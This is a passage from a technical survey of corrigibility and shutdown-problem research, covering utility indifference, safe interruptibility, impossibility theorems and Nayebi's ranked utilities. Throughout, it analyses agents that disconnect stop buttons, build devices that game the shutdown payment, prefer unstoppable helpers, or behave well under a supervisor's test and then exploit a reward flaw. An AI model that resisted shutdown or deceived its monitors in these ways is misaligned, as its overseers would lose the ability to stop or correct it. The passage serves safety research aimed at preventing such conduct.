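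The agent has to calculate the balancing reward itself. If the factory ran forever with Holtman's discount factor of 0.9, N would be 200 and S would be 100, so the balancing reward would be 100. With a reward of this kind, the simulated agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of power he reports for this case, from 0.2 to 5 steps per action.

The compensating reward also changes how the agent plans. Before the button press, it invests roughly as if the press would never come. In one simulation, it stopped production in step 6 to build a faster production line for petrol cars, although the press at the end of that step meant it would never use the line. In another, it would not give up a single car to save the equipment it would need to build electric cars after the press. Holtman stopped the agent from neglecting this equipment by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward function.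 The penalty applies whenever the agent's expected reward under the shutdown goal falls below a minimum. He accepts the wasted investment for the sake of safety.

### The conditions of the proof

Holtman proves that the agent acts exactly like one with only the normal goal (including the penalty) before a press, and exactly like one with only the shutdown goal after it. He states the first three conditions below as formulas and the other four in the surrounding discussion.

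| Condition | What would violate it |
|---|---|
| In every state, the agent's best action leaves its reward function intact | Something rewrites the function by force, or makes it worth the agent's while to change it |
| A reward function gives the same score whichever reward function the agent carries | A reward for having a particular goal |
| The world reacts in the same way whichever reward function the agent carries | A device that reads the agent's memory |
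| The normal goal contains no reason of its own to press or disable the button | A bet on the date of the press |
| Pressing or disabling the button uses up resources | A setting that the agent can change for free |
| The sensors report correctly | Dummies that the sensors count as cars |
| The agent prefers helpers that it can stop | Unstoppable helpers that are cheaper |

A *hostile universe* is one that contains forces strong enough to overcome the agent's incentive to keep its reward function. Holtman gives two playful examples. In the first, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles the function, which no design can survive. In the second, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the payment from its code. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied like any uncorrected agent. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward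 function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. With larger penalties, the agent may devote too many resources to protection against meteorites, or give in to anyone who makes a barely credible threat against its reward function.

The agent may be able to break the condition that the world reacts in the same way to every reward function. The term S in the payment describes an imaginary agent that carries only the shutdown reward function, whereas the real agent carries a combined one. Suppose the real agent builds a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects the shutdown function alone. The device never goes off in reality, but it lowers S in the calculation. If S fell from 100 to 40, the payment would rise to 160. The agent would still earn 100 from electric cars, so its total would be 260 after a press, compared with 200 without one. In the simulation, the agent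 built such a device and lobbied for an earlier press.

Holtman found this fault when he could not complete the proof without the condition and asked whether an agent could make it false. He then redefined the compensating reward so that the imaginary agents have the same physical reward function as the real one. The proof now requires only the top condition in the table and the informal ones.

### When a trivial gain decides

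Holtman also let the agent press or disable the button directly. The agent did so if that raised the step's production by 1 percent, left the button alone if that lowered production by 1 percent, and was indifferent if production stayed the same.

Carey found the same sensitivity when he added a compensating reward to his game with the sign error. The agent can either enter a state where the human is able to shut it down or go around that state. If it shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. If going around gives slightly less reward, even an agent with the error enters the state and obeys. If going around gives slightly more, the faulty agent avoids the state, and the human can't use the button to shut it down. Carey considers the second case just as realistic as the first, since an agent might find another use for the parts or computing power of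 its shutdown mechanism.

Making the reward for shutting down equal to the value of avoiding shutdown does not solve this, because the agent is then exactly indifferent and its choice is undefined. A rule that breaks ties by deferring to the human would apply whenever the agent's actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

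The invoice agent shows how small the margin can be. With the payment, working is worth 10. If a step lasts an hour and disconnecting the button takes a minute, disconnecting is worth 9.98, so the agent leaves the button connected. If disconnecting also frees some memory and speeds up the work by 1 percent, it is worth 10.08, so the agent does it. Because the payment has removed the large incentive to avoid a press, side effects this small can determine whether the agent disconnects the button.

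Engineers can make the button harder to disable. Holtman suggests that a remote centre send the agent regular signed messages that allow it to keep its normal goal, and that the agent treat a missing message as a button press. The agent would then have to break the encryption or attack the centre to disable the button, which would take far more resources than the memory is worth. The assumption that tampering is difficult would then rest on a mechanism that people can inspect.

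### Errors in the value estimate

The compensatory reward depends on an estimate of N, which may be wrong. Suppose the invoice agent's planner correctly values undisturbed work at 10, but the separate module that calculates the reward estimates it at 10 + e. Working with a live button is then worth about 10 + 0.47e. If disconnecting the button takes a full step, the agent does it only if the module's estimate is more than 21 percent too low. If disconnecting takes a minute, an estimate 0.4 percent too low is enough. An estimate that is too high gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed.

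If the planner and the module share the same estimate, an error in it does no such harm. If the agent wrongly expects 12 from undisturbed work, it also expects 12 from a press. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke require designers to calculate with the agent's own model of the world where that model differs from the truth. An assessor therefore has to establish whether the planner and the module use the same estimate, which is easier than establishing that the estimate is right.

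The formula that Soares and colleagues studied in 2015 has a different problem. It uses the utility the agent would expect given that nobody presses the button, which is undefined if the agent is certain that somebody will, because the condition then has probability zero. When Holtman simulated a version of the formula with zero in place of the undefined term, the agent lobbied for delay. His own formula instead uses the utility that an agent with the normal goal could achieve from the current state, which is defined even when a press is certain.

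### Helpers and successors

An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still build machines that ignore stop signals. In Holtman's factory, the agent could set up a second petrol line controlled by a helper that either obeyed stop signals or ignored them, at the same price. With the payment alone, the agent was indifferent between the two. The 10,000 penalty made it choose the obedient helper, because an unstoppable petrol line would greatly reduce its expected reward under the shutdown goal. The penalty does not affect the choice when the helper makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward function counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that capable agents will want helpers they can redirect.

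Holtman has a better answer for successor agents. Soares and colleagues found that their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and Holtman traces this partly to a model in which nothing can alter the reward function. He makes the function part of the world, where the agent can alter it, and proves that the agent prefers not to change the part governing shutdown as long as the button might be pressed. This kind of preference can be fragile. In Carey's button-avoidance game, going around the button state can also represent removing the parts that carry out a shutdown, and the agent will do so for a slight gain.

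Carey and Everitt state four conditions under which an indifferent agent is shutdown instructable, in a weaker sense than their full definition:

- Every policy that is best for the normal goal, supposing that no shutdown request comes, keeps the human vigilant.
- Whatever the agent does first, it can still obey afterwards, and so can any subagents.
- The agent considers every human instruction possible.
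- Caution costs the agent nothing.

The condition about subagents assumes what a proof must establish to meet the fourth shutdown requirement. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an indifferent agent does not prepare for a shutdown request, so it may build subagents that resist one.

### Letting the agent refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* takes a different route. It treats shutdown as one kind of goal update and converts an agent's original goal into one that accepts updates, as follows:

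1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost, as part of each action.
2. For each action, estimate the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it refused all updates.
3. Pay the agent this estimate immediately, whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus δ if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about this immediate payment.

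If refusing is free, there is no point in paying to prevent an update. The invoice agent's options look like this:

| Action | Estimate if it refuses updates | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept | 10 | 10 + δ |
| Disconnect and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect and accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent works and accepts. It loses its original goal if the operator sends an update, but with a discount factor of 0 it ignores that loss. In a small simulated world where a tile produced a shutdown request 90 percent of the time, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89 to 92 percent of runs. Agents from the four other training set-ups accepted it in fewer than 10 percent.

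The theorem assumes that the original goal is *basic*, meaning that it places no value on which goal the agent has. It also assumes that refusal is free and that the agent is short-sighted. A further claim, that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives, requires the world to respond to the agent's actions, not to the goal behind them. This is close to Holtman's condition about reward functions. Covering helpers also requires designers to know every action that would create an agent without the same property, and the paper assumes they do.

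The transformation tolerates some errors. The agent uses the same estimate for accepting and refusing, so it prefers to accept no matter how inaccurate the estimate is. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it cannot increase the reward by tampering with its own beliefs during the action.

*Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Holtman's approach works only if the model leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. This objection is too strong for the proof described here, which treats the reward function as part of the world but leaves out the rest of the agent's computer.

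Even a small gain from disconnecting the button is still a problem. If disconnecting it speeds up the invoice agent's work and raises the work's value from 10 to 10.08, disconnecting and accepting earns 10.08 + δ. That beats 10 + δ for any δ, because the agent collects the bonus either way. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore adds a condition in a footnote that disrupting the update channel must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off. The theorem remains true even when this condition fails, because it counts a goal as corrigible if a guarantee that the goal would survive updates would not change the agent's best actions. An agent that disconnects its button to work faster would do so with or without the guarantee, so its goal counts as corrigible even though the operator's button no longer works.

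### What no construction can deliver

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that two plausible demands conflict:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make a press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference*: if one action has a higher expected utility than another when a press happens, and also when it does not, the agent prefers it.

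The original example is about betting on a war. With a button press in place of the war, the same figures give an agent these four options:

| Option | Chance of a press | Utility if no press | Utility if press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: press likely, bet against it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B: press likely, bet on it | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C: press unlikely, bet on it | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
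| D: press unlikely, bet against it | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer B to A and D to C. Weak indifference requires it to prefer C to B and A to D, because C is better than B, and A is better than D, by 0.1 in both columns. The agent would therefore prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D, which is circular.

No construction can have both sane bets and weak indifference. The formula from Soares and colleagues doesn't produce sane bets. Their agent would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. Holtman's agent bets sensibly because, before a press, it acts like an agent with only the normal goal. But it lacks weak indifference, so once it has bet on a press, it has a reason to cause one. Holtman excludes such bets by assuming that the normal goal contains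 no stake in the button. The same reasoning applies to the corrigibility transformation, which also starts from the value of each action under the original goal.

A simpler argument concerns MDPs in which the reward depends only on the final state. Suppose there are three final states, people can correct the agent so that it ends up in the one they choose, and an agent that disables correction can reach any of them. Accepting a correction can never be strictly better than disabling correction, because the agent can reach the chosen state either way. Accepting is at least as good only if no other state has a higher reward than the chosen one. If people may choose any of the three, all three must have the same reward, which leaves the agent without a goal. Giving corrected agents a higher reward avoids this, but then an agent that people would have left alone has a reason to get itself corrected.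 Holtman's payment and the corrigibility transformation avoid both problems because their rewards also depend on what happens along the way, either when the button is pressed or when the agent chooses to accept correction.

Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its button, leave it alone or prevent a press. The agent reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects after one, and it presses the button if it has the opposite preference. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that receives the payment, because the payment removes the preference. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating its button, not about the manipulation itself. An agent that objects to tampering as such might leave the button alone even when it would rather keep running.

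Nayebi's impossibility theorem and Holtman's proof are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they cover different worlds. Nayebi allows for agents that can tamper with their own reward, and he avoids the impossibility by ranking separate objectives, so that the agent considers the task reward only after the safety ones. Holtman claims to meet all five shutdown requirements, and a sixth of his own, with a single reward function, but he excludes worlds in which the agent would gain by changing that function. Anyone who relies on his proof has to show that the deployed agent will never be in such a world.

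## What a proof about learning under interruption assumes

Utility indifference adjusts the rewards of an agent that already has a goal and a model of its world. An agent that learns by trial and error poses a different problem, because an operator may have to stop it many times during training, and each stop changes the experience it learns from. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

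A learning agent is *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions do not, in the limit, change what it learns to do. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some common learning algorithms have this property and that others need a small change to have it.

### The interruption as the agent's own action

In their model, an interruption leaves the rewards and the workings of the world alone. It replaces the agent's action for a while, as if the agent had chosen to act differently. If π is the policy the agent is learning, it takes action a in state s with probability

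θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

I(s) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. π_INT is the policy that then takes over, such as "stop moving", and θ is an upper limit on the probability of that takeover. An agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while π still approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

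A two-state example shows why this is not automatic. Let γ be 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

- Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.
- Always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, with or without interruptions, because they happen only in the second state.
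- If θ is at least 0.5, always taking a is worth less than 1.75. The first step yields 1, the second yields at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and all later steps together yield at most 0.5.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore takes b and never enters the state where people can interrupt it. A safely interruptible agent has to take a, even though this earns it less while the interruptions continue.

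### Q-learning, Sarsa and the training log

Many learning algorithms keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate part of the way towards a target. The *learning rate* α sets how far. Two classic algorithms differ only in the target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the *best* action in the next state.
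- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent *actually* takes next.

Suppose a press makes the invoice agent pause for one step and earn 0, instead of stopping for good, and the operator presses the button on a fifth of all steps. Disconnecting the button is still worth 9. Q-learning calculates the value of working from the best next action, which is never a pause, so it gets 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the agent learns to leave the button connected. Sarsa uses the actions that actually follow, including the pauses. An agent that works whenever it isn't paused averages 0.8 per step, which is worth 8 in total after discounting, so working now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Because this is less than 9, the Sarsa agent learns to disconnect the button.

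Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it draw a′ from its own uninterrupted policy when it updates the table, whatever the agent does next. They call this version Safe-Sarsa and prove that it converges to the same values as Q-learning.

The result for Q-learning depends on which action the training log records when the operator forces a pause. If the log records "pause, reward 0", the estimate for working is unaffected. If it records "work, reward 0", because it stores what the agent proposed, each press of the button lowers the estimate for working, and Q-learning learns to disconnect the button too. An assessor can check which action is recorded by reading the logging code.

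### What the assumptions mean for a deployed system

| Assumption | What corresponds to it in a deployed system | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The world is a finite MDP | The agent's input contains everything relevant, and situations recur | Free text, hidden events, situations that never repeat |
| The agent can get from every state to every other | People or software can undo every mistake | A cleared payment, a deleted file |
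| The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often | Exploration never ends | Training stops at release, or a filter blocks some actions |
| Learning rates shrink, but not too fast | A suitable schedule in the training code | A constant learning rate |
| θ reaches 1 only in the limit | The stop mechanism sometimes ignores a call to stop | A button that works every time from the first day |
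| The reward function is correct | The training score measures what people want | A score that the agent can exploit |

The learning-rate assumption is the easiest to check. The rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the n-th visit satisfies this, and a constant rate of 0.1 does not.

Irreversible actions violate the reachability assumption. The invoice example includes one, because nothing reconnects the button once the agent has disconnected it. If the assumption holds and the agent never stops exploring, the agent must keep trying to disconnect its button forever, and something must reconnect it every time. A simulator can do this by resetting itself, but an office installation usually can't.

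Better ways to undo actions would narrow the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility for deployed agents as the ability of operators to pause, redirect, stop and *reverse* an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. This property is much broader than the theorem's, which concerns only what the agent learns, so proving safe interruptibility in the 2016 sense does not show that an agent is interruptible in the 2026 sense.

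Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version without the reachability assumption, for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The proof compares this agent with an optimal one placed in the same situation at each moment. An agent that has wrecked the warehouse therefore meets the standard if it performs as well as any agent could from that point. No computer can run this agent, and the proof guarantees only its average performance over time.

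The condition on θ exists because an interruption that always succeeds could stop the agent from ever trying some actions. One schedule in the proof sets θ to 1 − c/log(t) at step t, with c between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of calls to stop after a million steps and about 5 percent after a billion, which few operators would accept. However, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. If she tries to interrupt only occasionally, θ can rise faster.

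The theorem doesn't guarantee a result by any particular date, and the bound in its proof is very weak in practice. If some policy can get the agent from any state to any other in five steps on average, and the exploration rate is 1/log(t), then after a million steps the proof guarantees only a chance of about one in 10²³ that the agent reaches a given state within the next ten steps. That is enough for infinitely many visits over infinite time. The true chance is usually far higher, but a claim about the agent's behavior next year needs an error bound for a finite number of steps.

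Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. A safely interruptible agent does not learn from being stopped that it was doing something wrong, so if its reward function favours a harmful action, it keeps attempting that action and the operator has to keep stopping it. The proof also doesn't cover interruptions that the agent should plan for, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong would like an agent to prepare its work for these, but suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

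### Several learners

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from overriding his own car even though he still can.

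The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best policy, but when several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace this definition with *dynamic safe interruptibility*. It requires that every action still occur infinitely often in every state, and that each update of the estimates, given the current estimates, state and action, not depend on θ. Q-learners meet both conditions, with suitable exploration, if each agent observes what all the others do and learns values for combinations of actions.

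If each agent learns only about its own actions, the result fails even in a simple game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent already prefers 1 and chooses at random on 10 percent of its uninterrupted moves. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward 5 percent of the time if the interruption probability θ is 0, but only 0.5 percent of the time if θ is 0.9. The first agent cannot tell that interruptions caused the drop, so they lower its estimate of the value of playing 0.

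The remedy is to signal to every agent when *any* agent has been interrupted, and to delete those steps from the training data. This works only if interruptions don't depend on the outcome of the action. An operator who presses the button after seeing a bad result breaks that condition. Suppose a type of payment earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise, so it is worth −1.1 on average. If the operator interrupts after every loss and the system deletes those steps, every payment of that type in the remaining data earns 1.

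Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only single updates, not the final result of learning. Interruptions can still make some situations more frequent and so lead a group of agents to settle on one stable outcome instead of another. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work because a network might overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

### Corrupted perception

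The agents discussed so far always know which state they are in, and people can interrupt them in any state. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) drops both assumptions. In its example, an agent has learned the best action for a state where people can interrupt it. An attacker then makes a different state look the same. In this second state, the agent takes its usual action and gets trapped, and nobody can interrupt it there.

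An agent that always takes the action it considers best never escapes. One that chooses the escaping action at random on 5 percent of steps gets out after 20 steps on average, but it also takes worse actions when nothing is wrong. The original theorem requires random exploration to fade to zero, which puts optimal behaviour ahead of escape. Åslund and colleagues keep some randomness permanently. Since a robot that acts at random near a cliff will eventually fall off it, they let the probability of the worst-ranked actions shrink to zero, which requires designers to know roughly how many actions are unsafe. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the corruption never happens. They prove that the agent learns well before an attack and keeps some randomness that could help it escape, but not that it learns correctly during one.

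### What the algorithm optimises

Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns about the policy it follows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, used this distinction to explain which algorithms are safely interruptible. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the distinction doesn't predict which algorithms ignore interruptions, since a version of Sarsa much like Safe-Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores them. Whether an algorithm does so depends on the equation it solves in the limit.

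Their model covers any rule that changes an agent's actions, including rules that inspect its whole policy. In one experiment an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and in each it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting earns 1 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation and, on seeing it exploit the flaw, forces it to abort at a cost of 3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

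| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | What it does | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the modified Sarsa | Reality | Tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught every time | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw where nobody intervenes | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves honestly in the test, then exploits the flaw | 3 |

An evolution strategy tries out many policies and keeps adjusting towards those that get the most reward, so it takes full account of the supervisor and learns to deceive. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are preferable, because their failures make the faulty reward function obvious. The experiment also shows that a safely interruptible agent with a faulty reward function doesn't hide the fault, but doesn't correct it either.

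Ignoring interruptions has its own drawback. In another environment, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward and then makes most of its actions random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Q-learning treats both interruptions and the whisky's effect as outside changes to the agent's actions, and ignores them. Designers can separate the two cases by logging the intended action after the agent drinks and the executed action after an operator intervenes, but they have to decide in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

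The off-switch runs did not meet the learning-rate assumption. Shrinking rates made learning extremely slow, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant rate of 0.1. Some runs of the modified Sarsa then fluctuated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, probably because of the constant rate.

### Policy-gradient training

Developers now train many systems, including language models, with *policy-gradient* methods. These adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if the rewards that follow are higher than expected. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search for a policy in this way can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested an early policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in one small environment. They found that it behaved unlike all the other algorithms they tested, but did not characterise its behaviour further.

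An obvious fix is to exclude interrupted steps from the policy update. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, for a simulated drone whose pilot or collision-avoidance system sometimes takes over. They still train the *critic*, the component that predicts future reward, on the whole flight, including the interrupted steps.

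This is reasonable for their purpose, but it would not make an agent safely interruptible. In the two-state example, the agent is interrupted only in the second state, but it makes the choice that avoids interruption in the first. Excluding the forced step leaves that choice in the training data, and interruptions still lower the reward that follows action a, so training favours action b. The drone has little opportunity to learn this kind of avoidance, because Conrad and colleagues schedule the training interruptions at random, whatever the drone does.

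*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the same mechanism for safeguards that replace unsafe actions. If designers treat the safeguard as part of the environment, the critic must learn its effects from data. The agent then learns about the safeguard as part of its task, which is what Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent.

Conrad and colleagues also found a problem that a theorem about the limit of learning doesn't address. Their drone remembers earlier observations, and its memory keeps changing while somebody else is flying. It was more likely to collide after it regained control. They tested three new designs that tell the drone when its actions are being overridden, and the best one reduced these collisions by 74 percent compared with a standard design that had the same training.

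Language models can learn from being cut off during training. To save computing time, developers often stop an answer that exceeds a length limit. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) shows that this amounts to a reward based on length, and in *DLER* (2025) average answers became shorter over training under both policy-gradient variants compared. Developers want the model to avoid this cut-off, and a fixed length limit differs from an operator with a stop button. But the example shows that this kind of training does not ignore interruptions by default.

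Some robotics researchers deliberately train robots to avoid interventions by penalizing them whenever a person intervenes. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that this works well only if the interventions reveal nearly everything about the task. In their example, a supervisor stops a lander that descends too fast near the ground, and the lander learns to stay away from the ground altogether. When they add a preference for its earlier policy, the lander lands successfully. No safe-interruptibility theorem can apply to a system trained this way, so an assessor should check whether the reward depends on interventions before examining the learning algorithm.

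Another approach changes the reward so that the agent has no preference about when it stops. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs while still performing well whichever length they got. In small grid worlds, the agents came close to the best possible scores for both random choice and performance. This is experimental evidence about particular trained agents, so it doesn't depend on the assumptions about infinite exploration, but it provides no guarantee outside those grid worlds.

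## Testing whether the assumptions can hold, and with how much error

Each of a theorem's assumptions can look reasonable on its own even if no system that anyone could build would satisfy them all together, which makes the theorem vacuous. Real systems usually satisfy the assumptions only approximately, because engineers estimate rewards and probabilities from data, so an assessor also needs to know how quickly the guarantee weakens as errors grow.

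### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware and software engineers have long dealt with the first problem. *Model checking* automatically compares a model of a system with a formal requirement and, if the requirement fails, produces a run that breaks it. As *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains, a successful check does not guarantee that the system does what its designers intended. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody ever sends a request. Similarly, a test rig with an unconnected stop button satisfies "whenever the button signal arrives, the agent stops within one step".

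The usual way to detect this is to replace part of the requirement with something impossible and check again:

1. Check that the agent stops within one step of every button signal.
2. Replace "the agent stops within one step" with a statement that is always false. The requirement now amounts to "no button signal ever arrives".
3. If the check still succeeds, the agent's response made no difference, and the first success was vacuous.
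4. If the check fails, it produces a run in which a signal arrives. Since the original requirement holds, the agent stops in that run, and an engineer can inspect how. Researchers call such a run an *interesting witness*.

Contradictory assumptions need a different test. A proof tool can prove any conclusion from them, and Certora, which makes verification tools for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), uses this fact to detect them. Its vacuity check adds "assert false" to the end of each rule. If the tool can prove that, no input satisfies the rule's assumptions. In one example, a rule looks up the balance of address zero. The contract always rejects this lookup, which leaves no starting state to check, so any assertion after it passes.

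Vacuous checks are easy to write by accident. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined their own catalogue of agent software for faults in the checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task. They found 47 defective checks in code that had passed review and shipped. Some passed when what they were supposed to check was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting its output. Another was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones, so it missed an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

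Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity found in practical work as a problem. For example, a rule about two operators pressing the button at once is vacuous in an office with one operator, and nobody needs to fix it. A vacuous result is a problem if the situation that never arises is the one the guarantee is meant to cover.

A proof can also pass these tests and still leave out part of the system. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) calls a part uncovered if verification would still succeed with anything in its place. For example, if a shutdown proof still holds with an arbitrary component in place of the stop circuit, it provides no evidence about the circuit.

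### Looking for a witness

For a theorem about agents, the counterpart of an interesting witness is a concrete system, however small, that satisfies every assumption and in which somebody can press the button. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies the related problem of finding vacuity in a specification before there is a system to check it against.

The search works best when the assumptions are written as equations and inequalities in the same symbols, so that one can look for numerical values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, the theorem is vacuous for every system. If there are some, the next step is to fix the values set by the deployment, such as the discount factor, the number of steps and the size of the rewards, and search again. If no values work this time, the theorem is vacuous for this kind of system. Dropping assumptions one at a time then shows which of them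 conflict.

Nayebi's corrigibility proofs make a good worked case because many of their assumptions are inequalities between a few numbers.

### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi starts from his impossibility result for a single reward function. It concerns POMDPs with three special features:

- a shutdown action, after which the agent earns 0 forever;
- a "rewire" action, which permanently replaces the agent's reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
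- catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive.

An agent that maximises one stream of rewards resists shutdown, as the plain invoice agent does, and rewires itself when it can. Undisturbed work is worth 10 to the invoice agent, while a rewired reward of 2.1 per step is worth 21. Such an agent also passes through a catastrophic state if a large enough reward lies beyond it.

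Nayebi's design instead adds up five utilities with very different weights:

| Utility | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | α₁ = 4 |
| Switch access | Minus the predicted change in whether the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | α₂ = 3 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 2 |
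| Low impact | Minus the average predicted change in a chosen set of other quantities, compared with doing nothing | α₄ = 1 |
| Task | The ordinary reward, between −B and B | α₅ = 0.1 |

The first theorem requires three gaps between the weights:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) × α₅

The proof requires c_min to be the mildest nonzero penalty that the low-impact utility can impose. With B = 1 and c_min = −1, the example weights satisfy all three conditions.

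The gaps keep the task reward from ever outweighing a safety term. Waiting scores at least 4 − 2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, even if the agent lies, causes the largest possible side effects and earns the worst task reward. Acting without approval scores at most −4 + 2 + 0.1 = −1.9. The safety margin is the difference between these scores, 2.8. The same calculation gives a margin of 2.8 for telling the truth and 0.8 for avoiding side effects.

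An exact maximiser in the one-round game therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects. Unlike the original off-switch result, this doesn't depend on how rational or well informed the human is. But it doesn't ensure that the agent does any good. If the human approves everything and the action is worth −2 to her, the agent waits for approval, gets it and harms her. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions.

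Nayebi relies on this ranking to escape the impossibility result. The ranking settles conflicts between safety and the task, but it doesn't solve the rewiring problem, because a weighted sum is still a single number. If an action replaced the whole sum with a large enough constant, an agent that counted the new rewards would still take that action. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the reward in every round stays within its normal range, so the list of assumptions should include that nothing can overwrite the sum. Nayebi suggests hard-wiring the five utilities, and he proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by attackers will ever violate corrigibility.

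The low-impact term contains two more assumptions. The first is that c_min is not too close to zero. If the term averages ten yes-or-no quantities, a change in one of them is penalized by only 0.1. The third condition then requires α₄ to exceed 2, and the example weights don't meet it. Predicted changes are differences in probability, so the penalty can be much smaller than 0.1. The February 2026 version of Nayebi's paper proposes rounding every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed amount.

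The second assumption is that the agent always has an option with no side effects. When such an option exists, the weights make the agent prefer it to any other, however useful. If the invoice agent can propose doing nothing and its list of quantities includes the bank balance, it will never propose a payment. Designers can leave the balance off the list, but then the low-impact guarantee doesn't cover the balance.

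### Errors in a single round

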